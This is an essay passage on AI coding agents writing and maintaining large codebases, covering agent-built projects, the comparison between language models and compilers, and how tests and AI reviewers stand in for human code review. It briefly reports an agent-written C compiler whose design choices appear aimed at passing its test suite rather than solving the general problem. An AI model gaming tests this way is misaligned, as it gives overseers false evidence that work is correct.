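Most of these codebases are tiny compared with an enterprise system of tens of millions of lines. The sequences of changes are also short, and many of the twenty requests in a BOBA chain do not depend on one another. If the number of hidden links grows faster than the code, agents will break things more often in large systems than in these experiments. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a longer run, in which a system called EvoX Genesis kept a software project going for more than a thousand agent sessions, with repeated checks that it still worked. The system's builders reported this result themselves, and it shows that such runs are possible but not how often they would succeed elsewhere.

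The experiments also make the agents' job harder in one respect, by hiding the tests for earlier requests. A company normally keeps such tests and reruns them after later changes. If the payroll program has a test for overtime, an agent that breaks overtime can find out within minutes and repair it before anybody builds on the mistake. Agents on a team with thorough tests should therefore fail less often than they did in the experiments.

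How much tests help depends on who writes them. The agents in BOBA could all test their own work, and they generally declared a request finished once their tests passed. Cuadron and Gupta found that these tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake. An agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into its test. If it thinks overtime starts after 45 hours when the contract says 40, it may write a test that expects no overtime at 42 hours, and every later agent will try to keep that test passing.

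## What happened when teams let AI write and maintain whole systems?

When agents keep making the same mistake, engineers can change the agents' tools and rules. In 2026, several teams published accounts of building large systems this way. Most of these teams work for companies that sell coding agents.

### A million lines that nobody typed

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI began building an internal product from an empty folder and decided that no person would write any of its code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the codebase had about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of it, at first using the GPT-5 model. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product by then. Lopopolo, a member of the team, estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken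 by hand.

The team accepted about 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), or 3.5 per engineer per day. Each added about 670 lines on average, so reading them all would have meant more than 2,300 lines a day for each engineer. People may review a change before it joins the codebase, but the team doesn't require it, and other agents now do almost all the reviewing. The agent that wrote a change revises it until the reviewing agents report no more problems.

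The engineers worked mainly on the harness, the tools, rules, documents and automatic checks that surround a coding agent. Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on missing tools and structure rather than on the model. When an agent failed, the engineers worked out what was missing and had Codex add it to the codebase. For example, they let agents start their own copy of the product, click through it and read its error logs.

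Agents have no access to decisions that exist only in a chat thread or an engineer's memory, so the team moved such decisions into documents stored with the code. It first put all its instructions in one long file, but the file left agents less room for the code they needed to read and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to design documents, plans and a list of known technical debt. An agent regularly checks for documents that no longer match the code. In a payroll codebase, such a record could include the bank's reason for the cut-off on the 30th, if someone had written it down.

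The team also restricted which parts of the program may depend on one another. Each business area, such as the app's settings, has six layers, from data definitions to the screens users see, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Features that affect every area, such as logging in, must go through a single interface. An automatic check rejects any change that breaks these rules, with an error message that explains how to fix it. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone such architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early. The team wanted strict boundaries even though it didn't have to read the code, which is consistent with the prediction view. But it didn't build a version without the boundaries, so nobody knows how much they helped.

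The boundaries didn't stop agents from copying bad patterns. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning them up. Then they wrote down rules, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and had agents search regularly for violations. The agents propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The regular searches give bad patterns less time to spread, though agents may add them as often as before.

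The team also lets few checks block a change, because when agents produce far more code than people have time to examine, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes. The approach would also be riskier for a payroll program, whose mistakes are harder to undo than those in an internal test product.

People still decided what to build, turned users' complaints into requirements and judged the results. The engineers could presumably explain the architecture, since they had chosen its rules, but they no longer needed to know how a particular function worked. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over years.

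### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Mistakes are more serious in a compiler, because one faulty step can silently break any program it translates. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. No agent was in charge. Each usually picked the next obvious task and created a file to show the others it had taken it.

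Carlini put most of his effort into the environment the agents worked in, especially the tests. Agents try to pass whatever tests they are given, so a flawed test can lead them to solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch those mistakes.

Linux caused a new problem. The agents had been sharing out hundreds of separate tests, but building Linux is one task, so all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini's solution used GCC, the established compiler, as a reference:

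1. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the selected files.
3. If it failed, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search.

Each agent could then fix a different file. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, so the search also had to cover pairs of files.

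Near the end of the project, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks on every change and enforced them more strictly. He also tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do. Under the prediction view, we would expect such breakages as a program grows and more of its parts affect one another. But the agents had finished the easier tasks by then, so the later changes may have been harder for that reason alone.

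The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, but it was not a full replacement for GCC. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC with all optimisations off. It also relied on GCC for an early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents' version took more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, studied the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he praises the design documents and calls the result a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem. He therefore expects the compiler to do worse on programs outside its test suites, and says its list of reported bugs appears to confirm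 this.

Lattner adds that the model had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM and had effectively translated large parts of them into Rust, the language of the new compiler. The agents had no internet access, but they were working on one of the best-documented problems in programming. They might do much worse on a system whose design nobody has published.

Lattner expects engineers at Modular, the company he runs, to understand AI-written work as deeply as work they wrote by hand. OpenAI's team had dropped that requirement. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, is also uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

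Both projects used models that were several generations old by December 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to what newer agents can do. The projects' methods are less outdated, since later teams also spent much of their time giving agents something reliable to check their work against.

### Rewriting software that already works

Many of the large projects that companies described later in 2026 were rewrites of existing programs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists such projects at Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub. It contrasts them with the programmer Joel Spolsky's famous warning in 2000 that rewriting from scratch is the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

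The most detailed account concerns Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that were making Bun crash. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of code. AI agents did it in 11 days, mostly using an early version of Claude Fable 5.

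Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust. Agents turned the discussion into a rulebook and listed when the program could safely release each piece of memory. Sumner read both documents, and agents tried the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but released memory while another component was still using it.

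He kept watching the agents and reading their output. About two minutes into the full run, they began undoing one another's unsaved work, so he had Claude forbid the commands that caused this. When he found a recurring error, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, written in a third language, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Anthropic (2026), in a guide to such projects, reports that the Rust version passed the whole suite before the team adopted it. Nineteen regressions were found afterwards, and the team fixed them all. That is few for a program of this size, though there may have been others that nobody had found. In one benchmark, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and "barely anyone noticed", according to an account that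 Willison quotes.

The new code still needs work. About 4% of it is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can use operations that Rust's compiler doesn't check for memory mistakes. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, describes a clean-up phase for more than 14,000 places where unsafe code remains.

Sumner kept the old structure so that his team could still maintain the program. An engineer who knew which file handled network connections in the Zig version could look in the corresponding Rust file. In Naur's terms, the team kept much of its theory of the program even though agents had rewritten the code. Bun's rewrite therefore shows that agents can translate a large system, but it doesn't test whether they can maintain one that nobody understands.

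Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, had AI agents rewrite a Python program as 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had no test suite to reuse, so the agents ran the old and new programs through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. He threw away the first two complete versions and improved the instructions after each. Claude then designed more tests and ran them for four nights, finding small problems that the scenarios had missed.

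The Ladybird web browser project translated part of its JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. Willison (2026) reports that the developer chose what to translate and in what order, and guided the AI agents with hundreds of small prompts. The new version's output had to match the old version's exactly.

These projects cost surprisingly little in tokens. Bun's rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust, and Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that this was not affordable before agents. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, headlines put the token bill at $120,000 and credited a single engineer. Together with the C compiler's figures, these imply a price of 15 to 20 cents per line,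 excluding the time people spent on rules, tests and supervision.

### A week to write, months to check

Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the central part of its most heavily used software, the Messages API, in Rust. Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps reach Claude through this API, whose traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that it then took months of testing and human review to make it ready for customers. The finished version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

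It took so long because users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers. Suppose a payroll program has always rounded half-cents up, and an accountant's spreadsheet depends on that. A new version that rounds them down might pass every test and still make the spreadsheet wrong. Anthropic therefore used the existing API as a reference, and teams of agents found and fixed differences between the two versions.

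Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well because the new program's output can be compared with the old one's for any input somebody tries. New features have no such reference. If a law introduces a new kind of parental leave, the old payroll program can't show how much to pay, so somebody has to interpret the law. OpenAI's internal product is closer to everyday development in this respect, but its users were mostly colleagues who knew they were using a test version.

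### Projects that did not choose to be examples

Builders also choose which projects to describe. A company whose agents produced code too tangled to use has little reason to publicize it, and a company that sells agents has a commercial reason not to. The projects are young, too. Codex had worked on OpenAI's product for five months when Lopopolo described it, whereas the compiler in Naur's example lost the benefit of its structure over about ten years.

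*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reduced the first problem by studying open-source projects on GitHub whether or not they had gone well. It compared projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with similar projects that did not. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed over time. For example, if output doubled in projects with Cursor but also rose by a tenth in the others, the estimate of Cursor's effect would exclude that tenth.

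Development sped up greatly after adoption, but only temporarily. Complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers also rose, and those increases lasted. Further analysis suggested that they were a major cause of the later slowdown. This is stronger evidence that complexity hinders later work than most of the experiments on agents provide, because complexity barely predicted whether the next task would succeed in those experiments.

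The two sets of results may be compatible. People still did much of the work in projects using Cursor at the time, so complexity may have slowed the people rather than the AI. Teams also choose when to adopt a tool, and a team that installs Cursor just before a burst of work would speed up and then slow down anyway. Comparing it with a similar project can't fully correct for that.

A survey from 2026 covers larger companies. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out for Undo, which sells debugging tools, as InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes. In July and August it questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports these results:

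- 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.
- 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause.
- 79% said they released software no faster than before AI.
- Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.
- 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it.

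The first figure sounds worse than it is, because a large company makes so many changes. If a company releases 1,000 AI-written changes a month and one in 3,600 causes an incident, its chance of at least one incident in six months is about 81%. There is also no comparable figure for human-written code, which causes outages too.

The finding on release speed is harder to explain away, because these companies presumably bought the tools to go faster. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to debugging and checking it. That matches Anthropic's experience with its API, though Undo's products are meant to solve this same problem.

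Stokel-Walker attributes the long debugging hours largely to code that teams didn't fully understand. The survey can't establish that, because it collected managers' impressions and didn't trace individual failures. The 35% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Many engineers work on code inherited from colleagues who have left, and nobody asked the managers how much of that code their teams fully understood.

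## Is AI to source code what the compiler was to machine code?

Practically all machine code reaches production without anyone having read it, which makes it far worse than AI-generated code by the standard of Undo's survey, yet hardly anyone minds. Programmers used to read machine code but stopped once compilers were good enough. Some engineers expect them to stop reading source code once AI is good enough.

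### What a compiler does

This one-line program in the language C calculates basic pay at $20 an hour:

```
int pay(int hours) { return 20 * hours; }
```

A processor can't run this text. It runs machine code, in which numbers stand for very simple instructions. Assembly language is a readable notation for machine code, with one line per instruction. A compiler could translate the pay program like this:

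```
imul eax, edi, 20
ret
```

It could also translate it like this:

```
lea  eax, [rdi+rdi*4]
sal  eax, 2
ret
```

Both versions read the hours from the register edi, the lower half of rdi, and return the answer in eax. The shorter version multiplies the hours by 20. The longer one adds the hours to four times the hours, then shifts the result two binary places to the left, which multiplies it by four. For 45 hours, this gives 225 and then 900. Compilers often produce the longer version because processors have traditionally been slow at multiplying.

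The number 20 doesn't appear in the longer version, but the programmer doesn't need to look for it. Both versions give the same pay for the same hours, and if the rate changes, she edits the line of C and recompiles.

### Why programmers stopped reading machine code

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine code or assembly language. John Backus led the team at IBM that built Fortran, the first widely used high-level language. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981), he recalls that programmers thought, with good reason, that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs. The "automatic programming" systems they had tried slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Enthusiasts also advertised some of these systems as having almost human abilities to understand what users needed, when they actually did clerical work clumsily.

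Backus believed that programmers would reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so his team treated speed as the main problem. The team told customers to expect the compiler in about six months, but it took over two years and came out in April 1957. The compiler rearranged calculations in ways its makers would not have thought of, and its output startled the programmers who studied it. A year after its release, over half of 26 IBM installations surveyed were using Fortran for most of their problems.

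Speed made Fortran acceptable, but programmers also had to be able to ignore the compiler's output when something went wrong. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes an early user who wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions, and the program gave wrong results. He found the mistake in one of his own statements without inspecting the computer's memory, then corrected it and recompiled the program. He never had to look at the 1,000 instructions because he could tell what they did from the 47 statements.

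That was not always true in the early years. Until late summer 1957, the team kept receiving reports of compiler faults by telegram, letter and phone, and sent out corrections on punched cards. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that assembly long remained the "court of last resort" for finding out why a program didn't work.

### The case for the analogy

Haldar, who defended forgetting as a normal part of programming, compared language models to compilers in early 2023 in *LLMs are compilers*. A compiler translates a language such as C++ into machine code, and a language model translates English into a language such as C++. He noted that people using AI tools already avoided debugging the generated code, and instead changed the request until the code worked or rewrote the code themselves. He predicted that models would "sooner or later" be as reliable as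 compilers. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compiler research, also lists English-to-code generation among the translations between levels of abstraction that define a compiler.

Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, finds that programmers in the 1950s objected to compilers much as programmers now object to AI. They said that compiled code would be slow, that they would lose control of the machine, and, less openly, that newcomers would take over a skilled trade. The history supports him on one important point, which is that sceptics in 1954 were right about the systems they had seen but wrong about the next one. Anyone who argues from the mistakes of current models could be wrong about later models in the same way.

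Carson Gross, who created the web programming library htmx, calls the comparison a category error for three reasons. Compilers are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, and models are not. People keep the source code they compile but usually don't keep the requests they give a model. And a compiler's output is limited to machine code, while a model may produce any kind of software.

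The last reason is the weakest, because machine code can express every program that C can, so the domain is narrow only in its vocabulary. The other two need more attention, because people often treat determinism as the main issue and say little about which text they keep.

### Does it matter that models give different answers?

A model that gets the same request twice will probably write two different programs. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unpredictable parts. For example, nobody knows exactly when a running program will clear out its unused memory, yet the program gives the right answer. He recommends managing models the same way, with detailed specifications, tests and repeated correction.

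*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a programmer's essay, rejects the compiler analogy but agrees with Haldar about determinism. It gives the example of a compiler that picks registers at random. The machine code would differ every time, but the compiler would be just as useful because the code would always do what the source code specifies. A programmer can also make a model's answers repeatable, or nearly so, by turning off the random choice between possible next words, but the model would then make the same mistakes every time.

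The compiler's real obligation is to preserve meaning. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines this precisely. Requiring the source and the compiled program to have exactly the same possible behaviours would be too strict, because some languages deliberately leave choices to the compiler. Suppose a C program calls deduct(next(), next()), where each next() reads a number from a file containing 900 and then 50. C doesn't say which of the two calls happens first, so the program may calculate 900 − 50 or 50 − 900. Leroy therefore asks only that

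behaviours(compiled program) ⊆ behaviours(source program),

provided the source never does anything that the language leaves undefined. In other words, whatever the compiled program does must be something the source allowed.

By this definition, an example that critics use against AI models counts in the models' favour. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes asking three leading models to translate a C function that returns *n* + 1 into Python, and all three wrote a Python function that returns *n* + 1. The security company objects that the meaning has changed. A C integer usually has 32 bits, so the largest is 2,147,483,647, and the C standard doesn't define what happens when a program adds one to it. Python returns 2,147,483,648. But the C standard allows any result in that case, and the two functions agree for every other input, so by that standard the models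 translated correctly. Trail of Bits also points out that the translation could still break a program whose author had relied on what one particular compiler did at the limit.

### One request, two faithful programs

Leroy's definition can't be applied to a request in English unless somebody can say which behaviours the request allows. Suppose a shop asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers" from this list:

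| Record | Name | Email | Address last updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria Silva | maria@example.com | 2021 |
| 2 | Maria Silva | maria@example.com | 2026 |
| 3 | Maria Silva | msilva@example.com | 2024 |
| 4 | João Silva | maria@example.com | 2025 |

One program treats records with the same email as the same customer and keeps each customer's earliest record. It keeps records 1 and 3, and deletes João's record because he shares an email account with Maria. Another program matches customers by name and also keeps the earliest record. It keeps records 1 and 4, and deletes record 3, which may belong to a different Maria Silva. Both programs delete Maria's current address. Each does what the shop asked for, and can be free of bugs and give the same result every time.

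A C compiler sometimes has a choice too, but the C standard lists 52 kinds of behaviour that it leaves open and 191 that it leaves undefined, so a careful programmer can avoid them. No such list exists for English, so the shop owner can't check which choices she has left to the agent. If she doesn't notice that "duplicate" has several meanings, she won't know that the agent chose one.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured how much this kind of ambiguity increases the inconsistency among a model's answers to the same request. They took 1,304 programming problems and rewrote each in four ambiguous ways. One rewritten request, similar to the shop's, was for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers, which could turn 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 into either 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 3, 5. They collected five answers per request from each model and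 counted the pairs of answers that behaved differently on at least one test. On a set of 164 problems, the share of such pairs rose from 14% with the clear wording to 28% with the ambiguous wording for GPT-4, and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3.

These models came out in 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Some of the disagreement also came from ordinary mistakes, since it occurred even when the wording was clear. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but programming skill can't tell a model which Maria the shop wants to keep. A model could ask, but the older ones were bad at judging when to, since about half of the requests they flagged as ambiguous were clear.

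An agent working in an existing codebase can also use the code already there. If the rest of the shop's program identifies customers by email, the agent can do the same. This makes the request much less ambiguous, but only because the existing code specifies what the English leaves out. Anyone who wanted to know what the request meant would then have to read that code.

Dijkstra objected to programming in ordinary language in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He considered formal notation a privilege rather than the burden most people think computers impose on them, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought the naturalness of our native language was mostly the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". With algebra, he wrote, schoolchildren can learn to do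 what once took a genius. He also argued that giving the machine more work doesn't necessarily leave people with less, because communication between them is work too.

He suspected that machines programmed in Dutch or English would be as hard to build as to use. Such machines now exist, and untrained people use them to make small programs, so he was too pessimistic about both building and using them. His argument about precision is stronger. Suppose the shop owner adds that customers are the same if their emails match, unless the names differ, in which case the newest record counts for each name. She is then writing a program in awkward notation.

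### How compilers earned trust

Compilers do not always preserve meaning either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years looking for faults with a tool called Csmith. It works in four steps:

1. Csmith writes a random C program that has only one possible meaning.
2. Several compilers translate it.
3. The researchers run every translation and compare the outputs.
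4. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the majority usually shows which.

The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested, including some that companies used for safety-critical equipment, sometimes crashed and sometimes silently generated programs that produced wrong results. One version of GCC, shipped with the Ubuntu operating system, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

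The developers of GCC and LLVM fixed most of the bugs, in LLVM's case often within hours. The researchers then compiled a million random programs with ten versions of LLVM. The newest, version 2.8, mistranslated about two programs per million, compared with 300 to 75,000 per million for the earlier versions. This result overstates version 2.8's reliability, because its developers had just fixed the kinds of bugs that Csmith was good at finding. Still, it shows how quickly a compiler can improve when someone can prove that its output is wrong.

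Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in roughly 1.3% of requests in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, thousands of times more often than LLVM 2.8 mistranslated a program. The two figures measure different things, since changing a codebase is harder than translating a function and Csmith's programs are deliberately strange. Models have also been improving fast, so Haldar may yet be right about reliability.

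But Csmith's method doesn't work for English requests. It relies on programs having only one meaning, so that two correct compilers must agree. If two agents produce different customer lists for the shop, both could be right, and a majority vote would only show which interpretation is more common. Reliability is hard to measure, let alone improve, without a standard for a correct answer.

### What a proved compiler leaves out

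One C compiler, CompCert, has better evidence for its correctness than testing. Its developers, led by Leroy, used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. According to CompCert's manual, they proved that if CompCert translates a source program without reporting an error, the translation's observable behavior is one the source allowed, or an improvement on one. For example, the translation might leave out a division by zero whose result the program never uses, so that the program no longer crashes.

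The theorem leaves out a good deal:

- **The ends of the process.** It begins after CompCert has read and simplified the C text, and ends before other tools turn the assembly into a finished program. Some 10% of the compiler's algorithms are unproved.
- **Speed and memory.** "Observable" behaviour covers what the program reads and writes and how it ends, but not how long it takes or how much memory it uses.
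- **Programs that CompCert refuses to translate.** As Leroy points out, a compiler that always reported an error would satisfy the theorem and be useless.
- **Mistakes in the source.** If a programmer types 1.6 for an overtime rate that should be 1.5, CompCert's translation will faithfully overpay everybody.

The Csmith team found that early versions of CompCert got some comparisons of negative numbers wrong, and traced the fault to a part of the compiler that nobody had proved correct. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover more of that part. The version then under development was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith found no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time.

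### Where to look when something goes wrong

Very few programmers use a compiler that has been proved correct, so proof can't be the main reason they trust compilers. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, thinks they trust compilers because developers can trace a reported bug to faulty lines in the compiler's source code, repair them, and add a test to make sure the bug doesn't come back. He regards a good compiler as the product of a community with engineering standards, as well as a piece of code. He argues that nobody can repair a language model this way, because researchers can't yet find which of its internal numbers caused a mistake, or adjust them to fix that mistake alone.

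Teams that use agents have found a partial substitute. Sumner changed the agents' instructions when he saw a recurring error in Bun's rewrite, and OpenAI's engineers added automatic checks. These fixes help only one company's codebase, whereas a fix to GCC helps everyone who uses it, and they may need revising when the model changes. But they stop many mistakes from recurring, so the difference Eline describes is smaller in practice.

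A compiler user can also tell whether an error is in the source or the compiler. If the payroll program overpays, she reads the C. If the rate there is 1.6, the source is wrong, and if it is 1.5 but the program pays 1.6, the compiler is wrong. When the shop loses João's record, it can't tell whether the request was unclear or the agent misread it. It can only read the code to see what the program does, which the analogy implied would be unnecessary.

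This is also why Gross's point about keeping the source matters. A C programmer keeps the C and can throw away the machine code because she can regenerate it at any time. A team that uses agents keeps the code and usually throws away the requests. Even if it saved every request, it couldn't safely throw away the code, because a new model might interpret "remove duplicate customers" differently and write code that drops customers who had been in the list for years. In the compiler analogy, the team's code is therefore still the source. Loukides makes the same argument about model updates and concludes that source code remains the layer that determines what a program does.

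### What would make the analogy hold

AI already comes close to being a compiler when the input is a program. Bun's agents translated Zig into Rust, and the old version and its million checks showed what the new one had to do. But the agents couldn't guarantee that their translation was correct. Leroy describes a way to get that guarantee without trusting the translator. A separate checker compares each translation with its source and rejects any that it can't confirm. If somebody has proved the checker correct, the translator and checker together are as trustworthy as a compiler that has been proved correct.

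For new software, people would also have to write something with a definite meaning. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language for this, in which the programmer writes only what must be true of the result. To get the largest number in a list, for example, she writes that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is greater. A model then writes the code and a proof that the code meets those conditions, and a conventional program checks the proof.

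The model must also prove that the facts leave it no choice. If *o*₁ and *o*₂ are both acceptable outputs for the same input, the proof has to show that

*o*₁ = *o*₂.

The shop's request would fail here even after the owner decided to compare emails. She might specify that every email in the old list appears exactly once in the new one. Records 1, 2 and 4 share an email, so a list that kept any one of them would meet her specification, and no proof could show that the three possible lists are the same. She would have to say which record to keep before she got a program.

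Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications of 70 to 166 lines to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both models completed every proof. People could therefore throw away the code and regenerate it, as they do with machine code. As with CompCert, the guarantee doesn't cover speed. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's final program took 0.13 seconds and GPT's took 48 seconds. Claude's work on the three programs, including a round of optimisation, took 21 hours and cost about $1,026, compared with 33 minutes and $47 for GPT. A conventional compiler would translate programs of that size in seconds.

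The programmer would still have to understand the specification, which isn't always shorter than the code. For a data-compression program, the specification has 81 lines and GPT's first version of the code has 72. The specification for Djinnlang's own translator has 4,088 lines, compared with 4,715 lines of code that implement it, though some of the specification is deliberate repetition that lets the checker catch contradictions. The checker caught four mistakes in the draft this way, but it can't catch a mistake that contradicts nothing else in the specification, such as a rule that treats everyone who shares an email as one customer.

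## What could take the place of people reading the code?

Programmers have long reviewed one another's source code before accepting it, though hardly anyone reads a compiler's output. Code review is too slow to keep up with agents. DevOps Paradox's *AI Writes the Code. Who Understands It?* (2026), a podcast episode, estimates that an agent can write 200 or 300 lines a minute, while a person can review perhaps 40. A team that stops reading the code needs another way to get the benefits of reading it.

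### What reading was for

People who read code catch defects. Coding Horror's *Code Reviews* quotes old averages from Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete*, in which code inspections found 60% of defects, while tests of small units found 25% and tests of several parts together found 45%. Those inspections were slower and more formal than most reviews today, which probably find a smaller share.

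In 2013 Microsoft researchers classified 570 code review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects, as Osmani (2026) reports in *The Code Nobody Reads*. In the rest, reviewers taught colleagues, shared context, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's norms.

Review also gives someone a basis for taking responsibility for the result. An engineer's essay, *does code review still matter*, points out that whoever approves a change shares the blame if it causes a disaster. Five substitutes serve these purposes to different degrees.

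| Substitute | Catching faults | Spreading knowledge | Grounds to answer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Faults that somebody thought to test for | A record of what the program should do, seldom why | Some, for a person who knows what the tests cover |
| Review by another model | Some faults, including ones nobody foresaw | Only if people read the comments | Weak |
| Enforced design rules | Breaches of the rules | A record of how the parts fit together | Some, for the structure |
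| Monitoring and quick reversal | Visible faults, after they happen | Evidence of what the system does | Some, where people can undo the harm |
| Formal verification | Every breach of the specification | Only through the specification | Strong, within the specification |

### How much do tests miss?

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, counts an agent's change as correct if it passes a set of tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that about 20% of the passing changes from the 30 best agents failed when researchers strengthened those tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a mathematical specification for each of the 500 issues and found inputs that broke about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 changes that had passed every test.

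Both figures may be too high, because the stricter tests and the specifications draw on each project's official fix, which sometimes does more than the issue asked for. Still, passing the tests is much weaker evidence than it sounds, even though people had already screened those tests for fairness.

### Review by another model

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, may run its own experiments on it, and accepts or rejects it. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 of the changes as wrong, mostly for failing stricter tests. The most accurate reviewer, Opus 5.5 set to high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes, rejected 6% of the correct ones, and cost about 12 cents per review.

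Suppose it reviews 1,000 such changes, of which 167 are wrong, the share that the stricter tests find for Django.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes | 785 | 48 |
| Wrong changes | 76 | 91 |

The share of correct changes rises from 83% before review to 91% among those accepted. That is a real improvement for $120, but one in eleven accepted changes is still wrong, and a third of the rejected changes were correct.

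The reviewer may be better than this result suggests. Opus 5.5 itself compared the wrong changes with the original issues and judged that in 32 of the 55 cases the issue didn't require the behaviour the failing test checks. Accepting some of those changes may therefore have been reasonable, although Shen and colleagues say a person should redo this assessment. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI to review every change.

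*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes to real projects, each of which had introduced a defect that somebody later reported. The best reviewers found about a third of these defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by its comments would greatly overestimate its ability to find serious faults. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide which changes to accept.

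Their models were about a year old, and finding a third of the defects is better than it looks, because the projects had accepted all 174 changes. Anyone who reviewed them had missed the defect or let it through. Osmani also quotes a similar figure from Anthropic, which looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and estimated that an AI reviewer would have stopped about a third of them if it had checked every change. A reviewer that finds a third of what people miss is a valuable addition to human review, but these results don't show that it would find everything people would have caught.

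### Do similar models make the same mistakes?

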